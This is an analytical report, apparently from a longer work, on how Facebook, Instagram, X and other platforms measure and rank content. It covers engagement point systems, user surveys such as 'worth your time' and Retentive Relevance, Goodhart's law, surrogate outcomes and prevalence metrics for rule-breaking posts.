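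These numbers fit the survey poorly. Respondents had said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction, but a significant comment was worth 30 times as much as a like, while a stranger's interaction kept almost a third of its points. A reshare with a sentence added earned 30 points, even though many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

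Consider two posts, with invented counts. One is a friend's photo of her new baby, and everyone who responds is a friend, with an assumed multiplier of 1. The other is a public post attacking a political party, and all the people arguing under it are strangers. (In the feed itself, a ranking formula puts weights on predicted actions, but actual counts make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

| | Baby photo | Points | Political attack | Points |
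|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes (1) | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Reaction emojis (5) | 10 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Reshares without text (5) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comments (30) | 6 | 180 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total before multiplier | | 270 | | 1,420 |
| Closeness multiplier | | × 1 | | × 0.3 |
| Score | | **270** | | **426** |

The political attack outscores the photo even though strangers' interactions lose 70% of their value. A five-word insult from one stranger to another is worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends, and 23 such comments would have been enough to outscore the photo. The score would not change if an old friend saw the photo and phoned the mother for an hour.

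### No measurable gain in well-being

Facebook kept a holdout group on the old ranking for six months to test whether the change did what Zuckerberg had promised. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people to compare this group with users who had the new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected results from the leaked documents, report that the survey found no difference in general well-being.

The survey was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a sizeable average benefit. If respondents were split evenly between the two groups, it had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD. If only 5,000 were in the holdout group, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.04 SD, which is still small.

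A small benefit could have gone undetected, partly because the holdout group may have shared in it. People in that group had friends whose feeds had changed, and those friends may have commented on their posts more often. In the Carnegie Mellon study, people who received more comments also reported improvements.

Satisfaction with the platform changed slightly. In a 2018 holdout test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. If a fifth of users had given that answer before, the share would have risen from 20% to 20.1%, or one more person in every thousand. A 2019 document reported differences that were barely significant or not significant, including in answers about whether the feed showed people who were important to the user, which was close to the stated purpose of the change.

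Measures of activity looked better. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook staff judged it "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue, in a November 2019 note described by Metz. But MSI worked less well in some countries. By April 2018 it was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

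### Publishers, parties and angry comments

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Posts about self-care and animals reached few people, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

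Peretti had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own analysts found a similar pattern. In November 2018 one of them reported that, for BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites, links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The analysis does not show that the comments caused the clicks, because a provocative subject could produce both. Other researchers at the company wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

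Political parties said they had changed what they posted. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that "you use what works". Researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

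These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society, but the count began during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and those clashes could explain much of the rise. No country stayed on the old ranking for comparison, and a holdout group of users would have seen the same negative posts as everyone else.

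Facebook's data scientists eventually focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed from one resharer to the next. Early tests suggested that reducing its weight for civic and health information also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that the change be extended to other subjects. She wrote afterward that he was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Protecting a score meant to measure connection had become a reason to keep a feature that staff thought spread divisive posts.

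The company also changed the points. Staff planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments from about October 2020. They had already cut the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and now cut it to zero. Metz reports that they had considered 0.5 and consulted the communications department about which number would be easier to defend in public. In the example above, if all 30 reactions to the political attack are angry, setting their value to zero lowers the post's score only from 426 to 381. The post still scores higher than the baby photo because most of its points come from comments.

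### Removing comments and shares from political ranking

Facebook went further in 2021, but only for political content. In an August update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), Stepanov and Gupta announced that tests would put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. An internal statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues was more direct: "We take away all weight" that raised a post based on those two predictions. Under that rule, with angry reactions already weighted at zero, the political attack in the example would keep only its 20 likes, worth 6 points after the multiplier.

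Facebook used surveys to judge the tests. By May 2022 participants were reporting seeing less content they did not find valuable, and in July the company applied the change worldwide. In its announcement, Facebook counted the change as a success because it reduced the amount of political content in people's feeds. Reducing political content is a different aim from making it less hostile, and the published updates give no result for hostility. Political posts made up only about 3% of what people saw, so the change left the ranking of nearly everything else alone.

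Later evidence suggests that the company's wider effort to show less politics had drawbacks. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Social Media Today, reported that views of publishers Facebook considered high-quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and that complaints about misinformation rose. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked nearly 7.9 billion reactions to posts from 40 news organisations and concluded that news had become less visible. Neither finding isolates the effect of removing comments and shares. The company, now called Meta, has since changed course again. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, it promises to treat politics more like other subjects but does not state how much weight comments and shares now have.

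Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, defended the 2018 change by saying that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", since partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook created polarization, but Peretti and the Polish party had complained more narrowly that the change rewarded hostile posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering that complaint when he accepted that people would exploit any optimisation and said that a team was working to find and limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the earlier ranking had also used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launch.

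Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs, replied to the Journal's whole series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) without mentioning MSI. He accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argued that a company can reject a researcher's idea because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Leaked memos are indeed a selection, and some were favourable. One found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and more meaningful to users, than posts from distant acquaintances. But according to Stepanov's memo, the drawback that worried Zuckerberg was a fall in MSI.

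### Four ways the score came apart from connection

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target, and Facebook's score illustrates all four.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting on noise. The number of comments on a post depends partly on connection and partly on accidents, such as the time of day or whether the first commenter asks a question. A system that picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest accidents. If the score and the connection a post creates both follow bell curves, then, measured in standard deviations from the average,

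expected connection = correlation × score

If the score's correlation with connection is 0.2, a post that scores 3 SD above average would on average create connection only 0.6 SD above average. High-scoring posts therefore create less connection than their scores suggest, but noise by itself does not cause harm, since these posts still create more connection than average. Noise remains a problem in current systems. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes likes, shares and watch time as noisy signals that may miss what people care about.

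*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure outside the range where it tracked the goal. Among ordinary posts by friends, six comments may well mean more warmth than two, but the 16,000 comments under the BuzzFeed list came from a quarrel. People from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that quality tended to be lower where sharing was higher, especially for posts with long chains of reshares. Capping the number of comments that count would help. If only the first ten comments on each post earned points, the political attack in the example would score 156 and the baby photo would still score 270.

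*Causal* Goodhart means mistaking a correlation for a cause. People who comment a lot may feel less lonely because commenting helps, or because people with good friends have more to comment on. In the second case, a feed that provokes more comments will not give anyone better friends. The Michigan experiment randomised what students did, so it is better evidence of cause than a survey. But it compared reading with posting or talking to friends, whereas Facebook changed which posts people saw. The 100,000-person survey tested that change directly, and its null result is what we would expect if existing friendships explained much of the correlation.

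*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when other people learn the measure and adapt to it. The Polish party said it wrote more negative posts because of the ranking, whereas the extremal problem can arise from existing posts. A measure can be gamed even if only some publishers are unscrupulous. Cunningham imagines that honest publishers choose the most clickable true headline, while dishonest ones choose the most clickable headline, true or not. The dishonest ones have more to choose from, so false headlines will be over-represented among the most clickable. Readers learn to be suspicious, but not perfectly, so the imbalance lasts. The same reasoning applies to comments if some publishers will print anything that starts an argument.

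These problems need different remedies. More data can average out some of the noise, a cap limits extreme scores, and an experiment can test for causation. But publishers can study a new formula as easily as the old one, so a platform has to keep checking any score that affects their traffic.

### Asking people about connection

Facebook could also have measured connection by asking users about it. Psychologists have long used questionnaires on loneliness and perceived support. Platforms can ask users about tie strength, meaning how close they are to particular friends.

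| Measure | What people answer | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness scale | How often they lack companionship or feel left out | Many thousands of answers to detect a small change | Which posts or contacts made a difference |
| Perceived support | Whether they could count on someone in trouble | The same | Whether anyone actually helps, and whether they feel close |
| Tie strength | Which friends they are closest to | A sample of answers and a model to extend them to everyone else | Whether the feed made any friendship stronger |

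Loneliness scales come closest to measuring the harm that people worry about. A common short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale has three questions, on lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Researchers also use such scales when they pay people to leave a platform for a few weeks. Much of a person's loneliness has to do with work, health and family, so a new ranking formula is likely to change average loneliness very little. An experiment needs about 39,000 answers per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook can collect that many, but a small platform can't. The loneliest users may also be less likely to answer, or may already have left the platform.

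Perceived support is different from loneliness. A woman who has just moved to a new city may be sure that her old friends would lend her money, and still eat alone every night. Someone else may have plenty of company but nobody to call in an emergency. A platform that wants to know whether it keeps friendships useful over long distances might prefer the support questions, and one that worries about isolation would do better with a loneliness scale. Using both adds only a few questions, although longer surveys lose more respondents.

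Tie strength is the only one of these measures that can be used directly to rank a single post. Facebook already collected it. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Facebook, 2019) mentions surveys in which people named their closest friends, and such answers are better evidence of closeness than a friend list. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had made friending less meaningful. Since the feed hides posts that don't interest them, users can add a dull acquaintance without making their feed worse, and a friend request no longer means "I care about you".

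Closeness is also an imperfect measure. A person may be close to a brother who makes her miserable, or name a friend who would not name her. Close friendships also change slowly, so a survey of closeness is unlikely to show within a few months whether a new feed has helped. A platform could instead use closeness to decide which interactions count, so that an argument between strangers would add nothing to the score. It could then use the loneliness and support questions to check the result in a long experiment that gives whole groups of friends the same feed.

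## Asking people about single posts: "worth your time" and similar surveys

A platform can ask someone who has just seen a post whether it was worth their time, whether they want more like it, or whether it is good for the world. These item-level surveys are narrower than questionnaires about loneliness or support, which concern a person's life as a whole, but they can clear up what a click leaves ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when someone likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys, the platform can't tell whether the singer, the awards or the dress attracted them.

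Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. The practice seems less common elsewhere. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary on how companies design feeds, calls it "far from pervasive". Companies worry that answers will be inconsistent and that interruptions will annoy people. Many use surveys to track general sentiment without using the answers to shape the feed.

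### From a few answers to a score for every post

A platform can ask about only a tiny share of the posts it shows, so it can't rank a feed from the answers alone. Engineers train a model on those answers to predict what each user would say about each candidate post. Jonathan Stray, who took part in the workshop, said in an interview that this sounds ridiculous but uses the same technology as predicting a click (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*).

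Meta has described the steps for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. In a random selection of sessions, users see one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for people who are less likely to see the survey or respond to it. It reduces each answer to a yes or a no, then trains a small model whose inputs include the main ranking system's own predictions, such as how likely the user is to like the video. The model's output is a probability, which becomes one more term in the ranking formula. In its simplest form:

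Score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ) + wₛ × P(good answer)

In the example with X's formula, the election post scored 0.191 and the holiday photo scored 0.177. Suppose we add a survey term with a weight of 0.1, and the probability of a good answer is 0.4 for the election post and 0.6 for the photo. The election post now scores 0.231 and the photo 0.237, so the photo ranks first. Choosing that weight is hard. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise long-term retention, because experiments can try only a few combinations and observational data are biased.

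Meta's model correctly predicted whether a video matched a user's interests in 71.5% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. When it predicted a match, it was right 63.2% of the time. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is good evidence that the model works as intended but weak evidence that users are better off, because Meta used the same kind of survey answer to train the system and to judge it.

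One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically have a correlation of around 0.2 with users' answers. Such a model accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, so its estimate for any one post is poor, but it can still be useful for choosing among many posts. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions will get answers that average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 if the predictions were perfect. Several platforms also found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics, so a model with a respectable overall correlation can still predict poorly for the posts that matter most.

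### Choosing the question

People's answers to a survey about a post can change with the wording of the question. Workshop participants often got different results from asking users whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like the second one because people may not want to admit their own reactions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction, which is hard to accept given these wording effects.

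The answer scale matters too. Several participants had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate posts that were somewhat worth it from those that were very worth it. YouTube dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding".

According to Cunningham, platforms often try several wordings of a survey question and choose one by comparing the answers with internal measures of quality and sensitive content. He says this is why they ask awkward questions such as whether a post is "good for the world". Cunningham and colleagues relay the claim that Facebook chose that question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. A platform that demotes a post because of such answers can point to its users' judgement instead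 of its own. Cunningham writes that in 2020 Facebook told its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of user preferences.

An internal Facebook document is consistent with this account. It describes the "good for the world" question as supporting models that demote posts, but it doesn't show how staff picked the wording. If the claim is right, staff chose the question because its answers agreed with misinformation scores, so that agreement isn't independent evidence that either measure is valid.

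This selection may also explain why reports about surveys conflict. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most questions closely follow engagement and often contradict objective measures of quality. People often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", for example. Yet the workshop report he co-wrote concluded that survey answers typically go with higher quality. Both can be true if platforms try many questions and keep the ones whose answers match quality. A flawed question may also be better than the signals it supplements. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

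Facebook also tried to demote posts that users would call "bad for the world". The New York Times described the test in *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020). Surveys had shown that users were more likely to judge posts this way if the posts had a large reach, so a team trained a model to predict these judgments and demote such posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary praised the results except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". Gizmodo, citing the same report, adds that the company then released a less aggressive version that had a smaller effect on sessions and time spent.

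### Retentive Relevance: asking whether people will come back

Meta's researchers have since built a survey around return visits. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, International Conference on Web and Social Media, 2026) compared a new question with two that platforms already used.

| Measure | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely or unlikely are you to return to the app to view more posts like this? | 63,708 |
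| Interest Matching | To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 |

The team collected the answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, running each survey separately. A question appeared right after a randomly chosen video, even if the user had skipped it. To correct for people who didn't respond, the team reweighted the answers by age, region, activity and time on the platform. Reweighting can't correct for things the company doesn't record, such as whether someone was too upset to answer.

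Before the launch, the team interviewed eight people in the United States for about half an hour each while they thought aloud about the question. Seven of the eight (87.5%) could reportedly tell it apart from the other two questions. Survey methodologists consider five to twelve interviews enough to find most comprehension problems. The interviews support the claim that people understood the English question, but they don't show that people can predict their own behaviour.

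Answers to the new question had a correlation of 0.63 with Worth Your Time and 0.58 with Interest Matching. Bakhshi and colleagues read this as convergent validity, because the measures overlap but their correlations are well below the 0.85 that would make one of them redundant. These correlations are between each user's average answers for a category of video, not between two answers about the same video, and averages usually correlate more strongly than single answers. Some of the correlation may also come from the shared format, since a person in a good mood may tick a high number whatever the question.

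The pattern varied by subject. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, the new question was closer to Worth Your Time (0.69) than to Interest Matching (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it was closer to Interest Matching (0.65) than to Worth Your Time (0.51). This is reasonable evidence that the questions differ in meaning.

The main test was whether a survey answer helped predict whether the user would return the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues counted people as returning if they watched more recommended videos than the bottom 5% of active users. Their baseline model used 28 days of each person's history, that day's activity and what the person had done with the video. They then added one survey answer to the model. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen returner above a randomly chosen non-returner.

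| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Five points is a large gain from one answer about one video, and some of it probably reflects the person more than the video. A user who is about to delete the app may tick "very unlikely" under any video. Her answer helps predict that she won't return, but not which video would have brought her back. Only information about the video is useful for ranking, and the test doesn't separate it from information about the user.

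The team then trained a model to predict the answers. It counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive, counted the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral ones because they made the model less accurate. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the ranking score changes like this:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus α.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p).
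- Otherwise its score stays the same.

If α were 0.05 and β were 0.5 (values invented for illustration), a video with a p of 0.80 would gain 0.05, one at 0.50 would be unaffected, and one at 0.20 would lose 0.09. The team set the upper threshold so that 80% of positive predictions would be right, and the lower one so that 60% of negative predictions would be. About 40% of the demoted videos could therefore be ones the viewer would not have rejected.

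A 14-day experiment on the live platform gave these results, among others:

| Outcome | Change (%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The paper calls these percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so they are presumably percentage changes. Sessions per user, the outcome the survey was designed to improve, rose by only 0.03%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000, and the interval only just excludes zero. Complaints fell much more, which is better news for users.

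It is unclear how much of that fall is due to the survey. The model that predicts survey answers also uses signs of negative feedback as inputs, and a platform can demote posts based on those signs without a survey. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook did this in 2022. A model that predicted dislikes from signals such as taps on the "X" in the corner of a post raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Bakhshi and colleagues report no comparison with a feed that used only the negative signals.

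### What a return visit validates

There is strong evidence that Retentive Relevance predicts a visit the next day, and some evidence that ranking by it slightly increases visits over two weeks. The results don't establish longer-run effects on value, which the paper acknowledges in its discussion despite having "long-term user value" in its subtitle.

The 15-year-old whose log is filling up with crash diets would count as a success on every check in the study, even though the videos may be making her ill. She understands the question, her answer of "very likely" agrees with how well the videos match her interests, and she comes back the next day and reports nothing. The question also measures what people expect rather than what they want, so someone who is trying to spend less time on the app could honestly tick "very likely" about something they would regret.

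The best argument for trusting return visits, which Stray gave Hendrix, is that a person who keeps returning to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it. That is plausible for people who could easily leave and would notice if the product was bad for them. It is less convincing when people return out of habit or when the harm falls on somebody else. A single return the next day is also much weaker evidence than years of use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute goes further, urging companies to question whether even long-term engagement is a suitable proxy for value to users.

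Which survey looks best also depends on the criterion. Worth Your Time doesn't improve predictions of next-day return, since accuracy is 78.0% with or without it, but it performed well on misinformation in Facebook's 2020 test. A company that kept only the questions that predict return would discard it. Facebook's handling of "bad for the world" suggests that this kind of selection happens, because the company weakened that measure of harm to others when using it reduced visits.

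### Surrogate outcomes and early results that reverse

A company that can't wait until next year to see who is still using its platform needs a surrogate outcome, which is something it can measure now to predict how a change will affect the later result. A good survey score might work, but a score that predicts which users will stay does not necessarily predict how a change in ranking will affect whether they stay.

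In medicine, for example, heart-attack patients with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but also affected the heart in other ways.

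The same logic applies to a feed:

effect on later outcome = (change in surrogate × what each unit of that change causes) + effects by other routes

Ratings can predict visits even when a change that raises ratings reduces visits. Suppose people who rate their videos one point higher visit on two more days a month, and a new formula raises the average rating by half a point. The correlation may arise mostly because people who like the app both rate videos higher and visit more often. If raising a person's ratings by a point adds only 0.2 days, the formula's higher ratings add 0.1 days, rather than the one day the correlation suggests. If the formula also brings in clickbait that gradually puts people off and reduces visits by 0.3 days, the net effect is a loss of 0.2 days.

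Pinterest's engineers ran into a version of this problem when they looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting increase in use. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Days with an unusually high number of clicks seemed to precede the change, but when the engineers measured clicks per item shown, relative to the person's usual rate, the association became negative. The association with saving items was positive under both methods. A team that used raw clicks as its surrogate might have rewarded shallow browsing.

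Wang and colleagues describe their evidence linking deeper use to longer sessions and faster return as observational, and they ran live experiments before adopting the new signals. They also warn that a fixed surrogate can become unreliable as people's interests change, so it needs to be checked more than once.

Even measuring the outcome itself can mislead if it is done too early. At YouTube, demoting tabloid-style videos reduced watch time at three weeks but not at three months. At Facebook, users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality scores were more active after a month but less active after two years. Removing the scores had most affected clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. People click on these pages at first and may take a long time to learn that they are disappointing.

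Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse numbers now for an uncertain benefit in two years. The Retentive Relevance experiment ended after 14 days, whereas YouTube's result still had the wrong sign after three weeks. The experiment's small gain in sessions may last, grow or reverse.

A stronger check would test across many past experiments whether the changes that raised the surrogate early on also raised the later outcome. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends combining experiments in this way. It also recommends using one part of the data to pick a winning version and another to measure its effect, because the best-scoring of many versions usually owes some of its score to chance. These checks need long experiments, but the institute reports that most platforms don't keep holdout groups for longer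 than a business quarter.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used questions about individual tweets to audit Twitter from outside. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected, and hid from each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

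The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one.

| Outcome, as judged by the reader | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
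| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The chronological tweets also came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, so that choice can't fully explain the anger. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets separately and gave similar results for partisanship, emotion and hostility.

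Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. For each person, they scored about 20 tweets (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement-based feed.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement-based feed. When asked what they wanted, people mostly chose to avoid being attacked, and they were less bothered by attacks on others. When the researchers broke ties by preferring tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer favoured the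 reader's own side. With that rule, the researchers added a judgement about what is good for society to the users' preferences.

The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement-based system. People might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured reactions at only one moment, so it doesn't show whether the changes in feeling lasted.

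A real platform would also have to work with predicted answers. If answers followed a bell curve, using a person's actual answers to pick the better half of their tweets would raise the average answer by about 0.80 SD. Using predictions that correlate at 0.2 with those answers would raise it by only 0.16 SD. A platform has a much larger pool of tweets to choose from, which would make up some of the difference.

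### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their actions show they want. They usually trust actions more. People give up nothing by answering a question, and their answers may not predict their behaviour or may be what they think the questioner wants to hear. A Twitter user, for example, may say they don't want angry political posts because that sounds like the better answer. According to Cunningham, engineers often add that second-guessing people's clicks is paternalistic.

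Defenders of surveys reply that people click without much thought, whereas a question makes them reflect. The Twitter audit supports the claim that the preferences people state differ from those their clicks suggest, at least for politics, but it can't show which are closer to a person's interests. Cunningham also reports that platforms have often been disappointed to find users fairly positive about material the companies consider sensitive, so better measurement of what people say they want won't necessarily remove it.

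Words and actions are also harder to separate than the terms suggest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

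The values expressed in posts that people liked and reposted correlated with their own values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A platform could therefore show posts closer to its users' stated values, without any survey, by changing the weight it gives each action. The evidence on individual actions is thin, since it comes from 149 people over 24 hours. Epstein and colleagues also say the explanation still needs a causal test.

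Platforms can also combine the two kinds of preference. Cunningham finds that predicted survey answers help predict retention even when a platform already has engagement data, and Milli and colleagues propose giving surveys more weight while still using clicks. But both miss some harms. A reader who believes a false health claim will click on it and sincerely call it informative, and neither response shows what happens to the people she repeats it to.

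Item-level questions also miss the value of the session as a whole, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone can find each of 60 videos worth the time and still regret spending the evening on them. Some platforms therefore ask users about their whole last session when they start the next one, and one participant at the workshop recommended this as a step between rating single posts and measuring well-being. This method leaves out users who regretted their last session enough not to come back.

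## Counting rule-breaking posts or asking about bad experiences: Instagram

Meta's public reports on the safety of Facebook and Instagram rely mainly on prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content its own reviewers judge to break the platform's rules. In the third quarter of 2021, bullying and harassment accounted for 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram (NDTV, 2021). That summer, an internal survey had asked Instagram users about many kinds of bad experiences, and 51.6% reported at least one in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, has argued ever since that the company gives the public the wrong kind of number.

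### Sampling views and labelling them

Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on the company's method, gives the calculation:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated total views

Meta samples views from across the platform, and reviewers label whether the post in each one breaks the rules. If 20 of every 10,000 sampled views show a post that breaks the rules on nudity, the prevalence of nudity is 0.20%. Two people may label the same sample, and a third settles any disagreement.

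Meta counts views because a rule-breaking post may reach a million people or nobody. The method assumes that the harm from violating content is proportional to how often people see it. In a video about the metric, Facebook compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Sampling views also picks up posts that no moderator or user noticed, which a count of removals would miss.

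Measuring rare violations precisely requires labelling many views. Meta's page gives 0.18% to 0.20% as an example of a 95% range, which would take a simple random sample of about 730,000 views. Meta therefore samples more heavily where it expects violations. Suppose a tenth of all views are in groups, where 1% break the rules, and 0.1% of views elsewhere do. Overall prevalence is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.19%. If reviewers take about a quarter of their sample from groups and then weight each part by its true share of views, they need only about 570,000 labels for the same range. For the rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

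Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026 describes prevalence as steady in most areas, with these exceptions:

| | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

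About one Instagram view in 700 was of violent or graphic content that broke the rules. Meta attributes the increase in violent content to real-world events and the fall in nudity to language models that found posts its older systems had missed.

### What the count leaves out

Meta's figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct. The bullying metric is narrower still. According to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, it includes only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. For example, a reviewer who knows neither child can't tell whether "Nice shoes" under a classmate's photo is a compliment or part of long-running bullying.

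Some harms have no prevalence figure. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in May that it could not give one for misinformation in the way it does for bullying. Prevalence also leaves out the misery that a flattering holiday photo can cause the person looking at it, because no rule forbids such photos.

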